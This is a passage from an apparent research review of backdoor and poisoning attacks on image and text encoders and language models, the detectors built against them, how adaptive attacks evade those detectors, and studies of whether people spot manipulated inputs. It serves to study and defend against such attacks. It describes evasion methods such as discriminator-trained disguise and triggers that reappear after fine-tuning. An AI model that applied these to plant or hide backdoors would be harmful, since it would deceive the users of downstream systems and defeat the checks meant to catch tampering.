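An engineer can look for the collision by comparing each item's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, as in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). An image labelled "dog" is suspicious if its neighbours are labelled "fish". The comparison works best with the encoder the attack was designed for. The attack also works best against that encoder, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's encoder.

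### Hidden triggers

Feature collision in its original form affects one chosen picture. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) extended it to a backdoor that works on pictures the attacker has never seen. In one test, they tried to make a classifier mistake slot machines for terriers whenever a small coloured patch appeared in the picture. An ordinary backdoor attack would add pictures of slot machines with the patch, labelled "terrier", and a reviewer could spot either the patch or the wrong label. Saha and colleagues instead altered pictures of terriers so that their embeddings moved close to those of slot machines with the patch, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. The poisoned pictures were all correctly labelled terriers, and the patch appeared nowhere in the training set.

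Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of categories, adding 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target category. Before the attack, the classifier correctly labelled 98.7% of patched pictures from the source category (such as slot machines). After the attack, it correctly labelled 43.7% of them, although its accuracy on unpatched pictures stayed at 98.2%. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture and could be anywhere in it. They considered the poisoned pictures almost impossible to detect by eye, but this claim needs testing on people.

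The effect was weaker when the victim retrained more layers, and with a 1,000-category classifier, 400 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 36%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method fails on networks trained from scratch and presents an attack that works on them. This attack chooses alterations that push the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants during training, so it doesn't depend on a collision in a fixed encoder.

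### Spectral signatures

Most detectors of poisoned training data rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean items with the same label form separate groups in the trained network's embedding space. This is plausible for ordinary backdoors. The network learns to recognise terriers by their features but a mislabelled slot machine by its patch, so the two get different embeddings even though the network classifies both as "terrier".

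Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the group with a tool from linear algebra. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes one label at a time. For each label, the method

- computes the embedding rᵢ of every item and the average embedding r̄;
- subtracts the average from each embedding and stacks the results as the rows of a table;
- finds the top singular vector v of the table, the direction of length 1 along which the embeddings vary most;
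- gives each item the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².

The defender removes the items with the highest scores and trains the network again.

For example, suppose clean embeddings are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and 5% of the items are poisoned and centred on (12, 0) with the same spread. The average of all items is (0.6, 0). The variance is about 7.8 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so v points along the first. Clean items score about 1.4 on average, and poisoned items about 131.

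Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the two centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. With σ = 1, the centres must be about 11 apart at a share of 5% and about 24.5 apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps. An attacker could still try to evade it by planting fewer items or bringing the groups closer together, since either makes the condition harder to meet.

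To test their method for removing poisoned data, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to the 5,000 in one category of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In most of the runs they report, at most ten poisoned pictures remained after the removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The defender has to guess how many pictures are poisoned, and the method removes 1.5 times that number, so it always discards some clean ones.

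The detector mostly failed against hidden triggers. Saha and colleagues gave the detector the category they had poisoned and had it remove 135 of the 900 pictures there. It found none of the 100 poisoned pictures for eight of the ten category pairs, 8 for another pair and 55 for the last. Removing 135 pictures at random would catch about 15 per pair, so in most of these tests the detector rated poisoned pictures as more normal than clean ones.

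### Activation clustering

A second detector relies on the same assumption but uses clustering. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the output of the network's last hidden layer for every item with a given label, reduce it to ten numbers and split the items into two clusters with k-means. K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned.

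The most reliable way to tell whether a cluster was poisoned was to train a new network without it and have that network classify the items left out. If the network gives most of them their existing label, they are probably clean. If it assigns most of them to another category, they are probably mislabelled items from that category. Comparing the clusters' sizes is quicker, and it works because clean data tends to split fairly evenly, while a small poisoned group forms a small cluster.

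The method also lets a person inspect the clusters. For pictures, it displays a mosaic of each cluster. In a test with traffic signs, the suspicious mosaic consisted of stop signs with a sticker, all labelled as speed limits. For film reviews, a list of typical words exposed the trigger, an odd signature the attacker had added to the end of each poisoned review. An engineer could confirm either attack within minutes. The mosaic would help much less against hidden triggers, because it would show correctly labelled terriers without a patch.

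In the original tests, clustering the network's internal representations identified poisoned items with an accuracy of 99.97% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead gave only 59%. Bryant Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way" for someone who controls only the data to evade the defence. But poisoned items made up at least about 10% of each targeted category, and the triggers were easy to see. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

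### Removing the separation

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considers an attacker who controls the training. The attacker adds a second network, a discriminator, trained to predict from an item's embedding whether the item carries the trigger. The main network is simultaneously trained to classify items as the attacker wants and to make the discriminator fail. After training, items with and without the trigger have similar embeddings.

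The table shows how spectral signatures performed against an ordinary backdoor and the disguised version.

| Network and dataset | Poisoned items left: ordinary | Poisoned items left: disguised | Attack success after retraining: ordinary | Attack success after retraining: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 1.1% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
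| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% | 54.4% | 0.3% | 90.3% |

The detector discarded a large part of the targeted category in these tests because poisoned items made up 31% of it on CIFAR-10 and 46% on the traffic signs. Discarding the same number of items at random would have left about 54% of the poisoned items in the data on CIFAR-10 and 31% on the traffic signs. Against the disguised backdoor, the detector therefore did about as well as chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on the traffic signs.

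Activation clustering failed too. Tan and Shokri used an index to measure how well its clusters matched the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The index was at least 0.979 for ordinary backdoors and between 0.0006 and 0.642 for disguised ones. Even after they removed the more heavily poisoned cluster and retrained the model, the attack succeeded at least 74% of the time.

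These results apply to a defender who inspects the data through a network that the attacker trained. A defender who has the data could instead train a new network on it and use that network's embeddings. This should restore the separation, because the ordinary backdoor in the table comes from this kind of training.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, hid the separation between poisoned and clean embeddings by changing only the training data. They put the trigger on two sets of pictures, giving one set the attacker's label and leaving the other with its correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the picture's other features, which draws the embeddings of poisoned and clean pictures together. The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates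 by training with faint or partial triggers and using the full trigger during the attack.

Qi and colleagues put 150 mislabelled pictures into CIFAR-10, where they made up about 3% of the targeted category. The table shows what percentage of these pictures each of four detectors removed. SCAn and SPECTRE are later detectors that also assume separate groups. A "patch" is a small mark, and a "blend" is a second picture laid faintly over the first.

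| Detector | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive patch | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Activation clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

After SPECTRE filtered the data and the researchers retrained the network, the ordinary attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time, but the adaptive patch succeeded 95% of the time and the adaptive blend 69%. Two of the detectors also missed every picture in the ordinary blend attack, which wasn't designed to evade them. Near-perfect results on patches are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch other triggers.

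The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled pictures instead of 150. Even with the disguise, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the two groups when they fitted a boundary knowing which pictures were poisoned. A simple label check could also catch their mislabelled pictures, and this is the one test that feature collision is designed to pass. An attacker who had to pass both kinds of check would face a harder task than in either experiment.

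Every detector has to assume something about the data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned items is otherwise an ill-defined task. Without an assumption, a trigger is just another feature that correlates with a label. One such assumption is that poisoned and clean items form separate groups.

### Encoders that pass on a flaw

Tampering with an encoder can affect many systems at once. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack that retrains a clean image encoder so that any picture containing the attacker's trigger gets an embedding close to that of a chosen reference picture, such as a stop sign. Other pictures keep roughly their old embeddings. Classifiers built on the encoder then tend to treat triggered pictures as stop signs, even though the teams that trained them used clean data and saw normal accuracy. The attack worked on an encoder from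 Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, and the defences available at the time were not enough to stop it.

The main early test for such encoders is DECREE, from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). It needs neither labels nor access to the original training data. It searches for the smallest change that, applied to many different pictures, gives them nearly the same embedding. On a clean encoder, this change has to cover a large part of the picture, but on a tampered one it can alter far fewer pixels because the attacker has trained the encoder to respond to a small trigger. DECREE flags encoders for which the change is unusually small, and its accuracy was above 95% in most of the original tests.

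Later attackers have tried to hide both signs of tampering, the compact trigger and the unusual embeddings. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) trains a program that alters each picture slightly instead of adding a patch, with a penalty for visible differences from the original. If all triggered pictures get nearly the same embedding, they form a tight clump that a detector can find. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that explicitly matches the distribution of triggered pictures' embeddings to a normal one, so that the clump disappears. The paper also points out that a detector based on how densely embeddings are packed relies on a pattern that doesn't appear in backdoored encoders trained on pictures alone.

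DEFUSE instead has the defender train an image generator to turn the suspect encoder's embeddings back into pictures, then use a second, trusted encoder to check whether each rebuilt picture shows the same thing as the original. If a picture of a dog comes back as a banana, the suspect encoder has misplaced it. This check can catch tampering even when the distribution of embeddings looks normal, because it tests whether each embedding matches its own picture. *DeDe* (2024), an earlier method, uses the same idea.

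Tuo Chen and colleagues report that DEFUSE clearly outperformed existing detectors on encoders trained on images alone and with captions, and that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked. But it examines inputs one by one, so it can detect a trigger when someone uses it but can't certify beforehand that an encoder is clean. It also needs a reference encoder that the same attacker hasn't corrupted.

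### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

A buyer usually tests an encoder on arrival and then fine-tunes it (trains it further on the buyer's data). In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits this order. The attacker first searches for a trigger that has no effect on the original encoder but does affect simulated fine-tuned copies. The attacker then trains the encoder on the backdoor together with the buyer's likely task, and finally trains it not to respond to the trigger. The encoder behaves normally when the buyer receives it, but fine-tuning on clean data undoes the last step and restores the backdoor.

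Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the buyer would leave part of the encoder unchanged. One attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the buyer retrained every layer. Jin and colleagues let the buyer retrain every layer and tested the widely used image encoders ResNet, CLIP and DINOv2. On average, the share of triggered pictures that produced the attacker's answer rose by 57 percentage points between delivery and the end of fine-tuning.

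In one test, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 encoder with one collection of satellite pictures and the buyer fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then made the classifier change its label to "parking lot" for 87% of the pictures that didn't show one. CLIP was harder to attack than ResNet-50, perhaps because its embeddings change more during fine-tuning.

The researchers tried seven defences, including DECREE and DeDe. Six either couldn't reliably remove the backdoor without making the model much less useful, or seemed to work until further fine-tuning on clean data brought the backdoor back. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP models. The attack is also limited in practice, because the attacker must guess the buyer's type of task and the category to target, and have some similar data. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack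 carries over to unrelated tasks.

### Poisoned words and vectors used as triggers

Attackers can compromise text encoders in the same two ways, by poisoning the training data or by altering the finished model. In *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), Roei Schuster and colleagues poisoned the text from which a program learns word embeddings. Such programs place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so an attacker who can edit enough public text can move a word next to another or into a different group of words. This affects any system that uses the embeddings, such as a résumé search that adds related words to the recruiter's query. Each added sentence can look ordinary, and the altered meaning comes from how often words occur together across the whole collection.

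EmbedX, a later attack on large language models, changes the model. Its trigger is a vector that the attacker optimises directly and that need not correspond to any existing word. The attacker links several ordinary words to this vector. Any of them can then set off the backdoor, so searching for one suspicious word or phrase is the wrong approach. Someone with the original model could compare its word vectors with those of the altered model to see which have changed, but a buyer may not have a trustworthy original.

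Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, include continuous vectors among the triggers now in use and list backdoors in the embedding layer as a threat to shared models. In their own tests, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that some published attacks that edit a model's weights had succeeded on earlier models but had less effect on recent open ones, and that a published backdoor meant to transfer between languages failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

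### How far to trust reported detection rates

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most used visible triggers and wrong labels, which are the easiest case for detectors, and only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

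The researchers then ran 15 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments. A defence that worked on one dataset could fail on another. On ImageNet-1K, the defence Metasift reduced attack success to 1% or less while the model kept an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either failed to stop the attack or ruined the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller pictures and 100 categories, Metasift left the model with an accuracy of about 12% even when there was no attack.

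Spectral signatures also did far worse than in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after filtering was 41% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. The higher figures exaggerate the failure, because the method assumes that poisoned items are a minority within their label, and only the 0.5% test clearly meets that condition. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per category, so if the attacker gives all the poisoned pictures the same label, as is usual, poisoning 5% of the training set puts 2,500 poisoned pictures alongside 500 clean ones. Even in the 0.5% test, the success rate was well above the 0% to 8% that Tran and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10.

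Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which may have disadvantaged some, and tested only on images. For more than half of the defences they ran more than once, attack success varied widely between identical runs, so a single published success rate may be partly luck. Three methods for deciding whether a model has a backdoor usually detected backdoors triggered by simple patches but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves all labels correct.

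The way researchers count successes can also mislead. Jin and colleagues tested backdoors that make a classifier label tissue slides as "no tumour". An older attack had a success rate of 57% by the usual measure, which is the share of triggered slides that get this label. But many of those slides had no tumour. When they counted only slides with a tumour whose label the trigger had changed, the rate was 1.9%. By the same stricter count, the success rate of their own attack fell from 92% to 72%. A defence tested against the older attack could appear to have blocked a backdoor that hardly worked.

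### What a buyer can check and what only the trainer can

Someone who trains an encoder can inspect the data before, during and after training. They can run spectral signatures or activation clustering, compare labels with those of neighbouring items, check where suspicious items came from, and retrain without them. This is harder for encoders such as CLIP, because spectral signatures and activation clustering work through the data one label at a time, and CLIP learns from captions instead of labels. Some newer detectors, as Tuo Chen and colleagues describe, first sort the pictures into groups and then treat the groups as labels. The amount of data also makes inspection harder. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and attackers have planted backdoors in encoders by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data.

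A buyer who downloads the finished encoder can do none of this unless the supplier also provides the data. With the weights, the buyer can search for unusually small triggers as DECREE does, remove parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't use, and repeat the tests after fine-tuning in case of attacks like the one by Jin and colleagues. A clean result is still weak evidence that the encoder is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a few narrow kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights could find. A digital signature can confirm that the supplier released the file, but not that the supplier trained the encoder honestly.

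A customer who pays for embeddings over the internet has even less information, because they see only inputs and outputs. They can only measure accuracy, compare the results with those of an unrelated encoder, or run a method like DEFUSE on incoming pictures. All of these can miss a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. If the provider replaces the encoder, earlier tests no longer apply, and the customer may not know about the change.

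## Studies of whether people can spot manipulated inputs

Experiments with human viewers only partly support the claim that experienced people miss these attacks. In the largest experiment, computer science students noticed most of the altered pictures. Other attacks fooled nearly every viewer, and radiologists and passport officers often missed manipulated images of the kind they examine at work. Very few of the experiments involved attacks on embeddings or participants who build machine-learning systems.

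### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

People, like automated detectors, can catch more attacks just by flagging more of everything. Psychologists separate the ability to discriminate from the willingness to flag with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of attacks and 16% of normal items has a d′ of 2, as does one who flags 50% of attacks and 2.3% of normal items. The second reviewer is more cautious but distinguishes attacks from normal items equally well. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that levels of suspicion follow bell curves of equal width for attacks and normal items, which is seldom exactly true.

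### Twenty attacks shown to computer science students

Liu, Li and colleagues implemented 20 published attacks, half of them backdoors, and applied them to six image datasets for *Hide and Seek* (2022). Senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 20 items each. Some knew about machine learning or even adversarial attacks, but the researchers chose them to resemble system administrators and ordinary users of AI, not specialists.

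The questionnaire had three versions. "Informed" viewers saw each altered picture beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. One pair in ten was identical. "Knowledgeable" viewers saw three clean pictures from the same dataset, then judged single pictures as benign or suspicious. "Referenceless" viewers did the same without the clean examples. Liu and colleagues don't give the share of clean pictures in the last two versions. The d′ values in the table are calculated from their averages.

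| Viewer | Attacks flagged | Clean items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 |
| Knowledgeable | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 |
| Referenceless | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most published attacks are visible to people. This counts against the claim that experienced people miss them, especially since the viewers were students who typically spent only three to five seconds on each item.

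The referenceless viewers caught more attacks than the knowledgeable ones, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures, and their d′ was lower. They were more willing to flag pictures and worse at telling attacked ones from clean ones. If they had flagged clean pictures as rarely as the knowledgeable viewers did, they would have caught about 51% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues take the higher catch rate as refuting the idea that attacks escape people who don't know the dataset, but that rate doesn't account for these viewers' greater willingness to flag.

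Seeing a few examples of normal data helped most when that data looks odd. On MNIST-M, a set of digits on patterned backgrounds, the examples cut the false-positive rate from 48.8% to 30.3%. On ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in every version.

The averages combine very different attacks. Knowledgeable viewers flagged only 17.8% of pictures altered by WaNet, which warps a picture slightly, but 99.1% of those with a visible square. Measured against the overall false-positive rate, these figures give a d′ of about 0.2 and 3.5. Viewers noticed an Instagram-style filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the original beside it. Without the original, they flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time, because a filtered photograph looks like many other photographs.

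The informed viewers' task also differs from the other two, since spotting a difference is easier than deciding whether a picture is suspicious. The task matters less in practice too, because anyone who has the original can use a program to compare the two files exactly.

### Hidden triggers are easier to see than their inventors thought

The attack in *Hide and Seek* closest to this subject is the hidden-trigger backdoor, which poisons correctly labelled training pictures by moving their embeddings. Its inventors, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, thought the poisoned pictures were almost impossible to detect by eye. Liu and colleagues group it with other backdoors that add faint noise to the whole picture, and 70% to 80% of viewers noticed the attacks in this group. Liu and colleagues call poisoned pictures with correct labels "highly detectable", with or without reference images, because,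 they argue, noise strong enough to make a network learn a lasting association is also strong enough to see.

The figure may be too high for photographs. Five of the six datasets contain small images, and viewers found noise harder to see in ImageNet's larger, more complex images.

The ability to spot poisoned pictures is more useful in a small dataset than in a large one. In the original experiment, 100 of the 900 pictures in the target category were poisoned. A reviewer who caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 12.46% of the clean ones would flag about 70 poisoned pictures and 100 clean ones, which should be enough to reveal the attack. In a dataset the size of CLIP's, with 400 million pictures, the same reviewer would wrongly flag about 50 million. Looking at all 400 million for three seconds each would take 38 years nonstop.

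### How large a change people notice

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) gives a rough idea of how large a change must be for people to see it. Crowd workers saw a real photograph and its altered version for 2.5 seconds each, in random order, and had to say which was fake. Because every pair contained exactly one fake, guessing gives 50% accuracy and there is no separate false-positive rate. The first four rows of the table show a standard attack that changes pixels within a fixed limit, and the last two show the paper's own attack, D2B. All the attacks aimed to make an ordinary image classifier choose a particular wrong label.

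| Attack | Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Workers who picked the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | about 3 | 50% |
| Pixel attack | about 5 | 55% |
| Pixel attack | about 10 | 73% |
| Pixel attack | about 20 | 91% |
| D2B, weakest setting | about 18 | 48% |
| D2B, strongest settings | about 28 | 57–61% |

With three workers judging each of 100 pairs per setting, these percentages are uncertain by about six points either way.

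D2B limits changes to a network's internal activations rather than to pixels. It measures how much each neuron in certain layers normally varies, then limits the neuron's change to a set distance within that range. The alterations tend to follow shapes and textures already in the picture, so people overlook them even where single pixels change a lot. D2B isn't an embedding-space attack in the sense that an illusion is, because it uses internal features to make the changes inconspicuous, not to reach a chosen embedding.

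The pixel attack is a better guide to whether people can spot cross-modal illusions, which also add fine noise within a fixed limit. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 16/255 in their main tests. If their noise is about as visible as the pixel attack's, people comparing the original and altered images would usually pick the fake. But illusions still succeeded for 93% of pictures on ImageBind with a limit of 1/255, and the crowd workers were already reduced to guessing when the limit was 3/255. An attacker worried about human reviewers can therefore accept a slightly lower success rate and make a change that people almost certainly can't see. The proxy attack may need a higher limit because it also has to look normal to anomaly detectors. Its limit of 8/255 is in the range where people begin to notice the noise.

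Crowd workers are a risky choice for this kind of experiment. Liu and colleagues tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used in the D2B study, and gave up because the answers were almost random, even for pairs of completely different pictures. Random answers produce a score of 50%, the same as a perfectly hidden attack. But the D2B workers can't all have answered at random, since they picked out the strongest pixel attack nine times out of ten.

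The answer options also affect the result. *IAP* (2025) tested an almost invisible patch on 28 people with a machine-learning background, 82% of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of one clean and one attacked picture, and could answer that the left, the right, both or neither was adversarial. They correctly identified the new patch 4.2% of the time and an older one 94.5% of the time. A viewer with only a faint suspicion could say that both pictures were clean, while the crowd workers had to choose one. So an attack that scores 4.2% in this test may be no better hidden than one that scores 50% in the crowd workers' test. The contrast between the two patches is more informative, because the same people judged both.

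*Illusory Attacks* (2022) reports a similar contrast for short sequences from simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Ten participants flagged more than 80% of sequences altered by older attacks but only 32.4% of those altered by a new attack designed to keep the sequence consistent. The researchers conclude that participants couldn't tell the new attack from normal sequences, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest ability to do so.

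Attackers can't always make their changes this subtle. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) argues that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a network trained to resist it.

### Altered sentences

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks that swap words to fool a classifier of film and service reviews. The 378 participants were adults from university networks, LinkedIn and a paid survey platform. Each read five altered and five original texts of at most 50 words and said whether a computer had altered each one. They flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Detection ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack.

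Readers relied mostly on whether the text made sense. They flagged 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated unclear, but only 26% of those they rated very clear. Perceived grammar mistakes did not make them more suspicious. The swaps also changed the meaning for some readers. Readers agreed with the original label for 72% of altered texts, compared with 89% of unaltered ones.

People with professional proficiency in English flagged 64.6% of altered texts, while native speakers and people with limited proficiency flagged between 54% and 57%. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the first group as more suspicious. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that this group was better at spotting alterations, since it may also have flagged more of the original texts.

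These attacks target a classifier's label, not an embedding. If clear prose reassures readers, fluent passages planted in a search collection should be harder to spot than word swaps, but this experiment didn't include planted passages.

### Radiologists reading altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether breast-imaging radiologists could spot manipulated mammograms. The researchers trained image generators to insert signs of cancer into normal mammograms or remove them from cancerous ones. These changes fooled a diagnostic model on 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Five radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure.

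The table counts the occasional "unsure" answer to a real image as a false alarm. The last two columns show the share of all images judged correctly before and after a training session.

| Years of experience | Altered images caught | Real images not accepted | d′ | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 1.0 | 61% | 58% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 0.4 | 58% | 57% |
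| 12 | 35% | under 1% | over 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 2.1 | 82% | 82% |
| under 1 | 44% | 39% | 0.1 | 53% | 46% |

The readers' detection rates ranged from 29% to 71%, which supports the claim that experts miss many manipulated images. But these rates are a poor way to rank the readers because they leave out how often each one rejected real images. The least experienced radiologist caught more altered images than two of the senior ones, yet could hardly tell altered images from real ones. The radiologist with 12 years of experience caught only about a third of the altered images but almost never rejected a real one. Five readers are too few to show much about the effect of experience, except that it didn't guarantee a good score.

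In the training session, readers saw 100 altered images, each with the real version and a picture of the difference. Zhou and colleagues consider the approach promising because some readers then caught more altered images, but only one reader's overall score improved. Another reader caught 65% of altered images after training, up from 51%, but also rejected 51% of real ones, up from 35%.

The readers' standards shifted with what they had seen. In an earlier session, they judged 100 images without knowing that all of them were real. Three of the five failed to accept at least 40% of them. One of these three, the radiologist with seven years of experience, later rejected only 6% of real images when altered ones were mixed in. People who look for manipulation without having seen any may raise many false alarms.

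These alterations changed the part of the image that a diagnosis depends on, and they did not target an embedding space. A cross-modal illusion would leave a tumour visible. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist would catch such an attack more easily, because the software's answer wouldn't match the scan. The radiologist can notice this mismatch only by reading the scan independently and also seeing the software's answer.

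Wholly synthetic images offer a comparison, although they are not attacks. In *MAM-E*, a paper on generating mammograms, a radiologist with 30 years of experience rated a set of mammograms, half of them synthetic. The radiologist's AUC for telling real from synthetic was 0.49, no better than guessing. Decades of reading scans evidently do not necessarily teach someone to recognize a generated one.

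### Document examiners and blended faces

A face morph blends photographs of two people so that both can use the same passport. Face-recognition systems typically compare embeddings, and a good morph's embedding is close enough to those of both people to match either. An embedding-space attack produces the same kind of false match, but a morph is made by blending pictures, without having to optimise a vector.

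*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested professionals from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees who check identity documents. In one test, 469 participants compared a suspect photograph with a trusted one from an automated border gate. In the other, 410 judged single photographs. Specialists had retouched the morphed photographs to remove visible flaws.

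| Group | Correct with a trusted photograph | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| Face-comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Second-line document examiners | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| First-line document examiners | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| All professionals | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

The professionals did somewhat better than the students, and face-comparison experts did better than other professionals. The length of their training in face comparison or document examination made no significant difference. Individual scores with a trusted photograph ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%, so accuracy depended far more on the individual than on their profession. The four automated detectors in the study were more accurate than the human average.

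Some of these differences may reflect how willing people were to call an image a morph. The paper defines accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs. But the best and worst scores correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 400 and 180, as they would if accuracy were the share of correct answers. If it was calculated that way, the scores in the first column are close to detection rates and false alarms hardly affect them, because 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph, according to the paper's list of comparisons. In the test with single photographs, 120 of the 180 were morphs, so someone who called every one a morph would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the average professional.

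Knowing about the particular manipulation seems to help more than general experience. Godage and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which 14 people who knew morphing very well were right 97% of the time, compared with 79% for 42 inexperienced viewers. Most of those pictures were morphs too, so the experts may have scored higher partly because they were more willing to call a picture a morph.

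Warning people also helps. The same paper summarises work by Robertson and colleagues in which 28 people who had not heard about morphing accepted 68% of evenly blended faces as a match. When the researchers told 42 others about morphs, gave them tips and added "morph" as a possible answer, the error rate was 21%. In most of the other experiments, participants also knew to look for fakes, and often at least half of the items were fake. A border officer or content reviewer who isn't expecting an attack, and might see one in thousands of cases, will probably notice less than these participants.

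### The missing test of machine-learning engineers

Only one of these experiments, a small audit in *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025), tested machine-learning researchers on poisoned data. Six machine-learning PhD students looked through 100 sentences from a standard set of film reviews. Xue and colleagues had inserted one poisoned sentence, chosen because it passed all their automated defences. The attack avoids words whose embeddings are close to those of the trigger phrase. The students had read the paper and had unlimited time, but didn't know whether any of the sentences were poisoned.

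Two of the six students found the poisoned sentence. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusions from this, because the test was so small and one poisoned sentence in 100 is far more than a real attacker would need. The true detection rate for such students could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The paper doesn't report how many clean sentences the students wrongly flagged, so we can't tell how far the result reflects an ability to recognize poisoned sentences rather than a readiness to flag sentences in general. The students also couldn't see the labels. The attacker had labelled the poisoned sentence, a complaint, as positive, and a reviewer who saw both might have become suspicious.

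No known large study has tested whether experienced machine-learning engineers can spot embedding-space attacks. *IAP* tested people with relevant knowledge, but there were only 28 of them and they judged pictures with patches. A proper test would give engineers the logs and vectors they have at work, include attacks in only a few of the cases, and count false alarms. The input alone would not reveal attacks such as swapped vectors, which leave the text unchanged.

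## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Several research teams have questioned people who build or run machine-learning systems, who rarely take part in the experiments on human observers. Most of these practitioners know little about attacks on models, rarely monitor for them and can't say whose job it is to stop them. This could explain why a team fails to notice an attack. However, many run systems that outsiders can barely reach, so part of their lack of concern may be reasonable.

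### Knowledge and expectations

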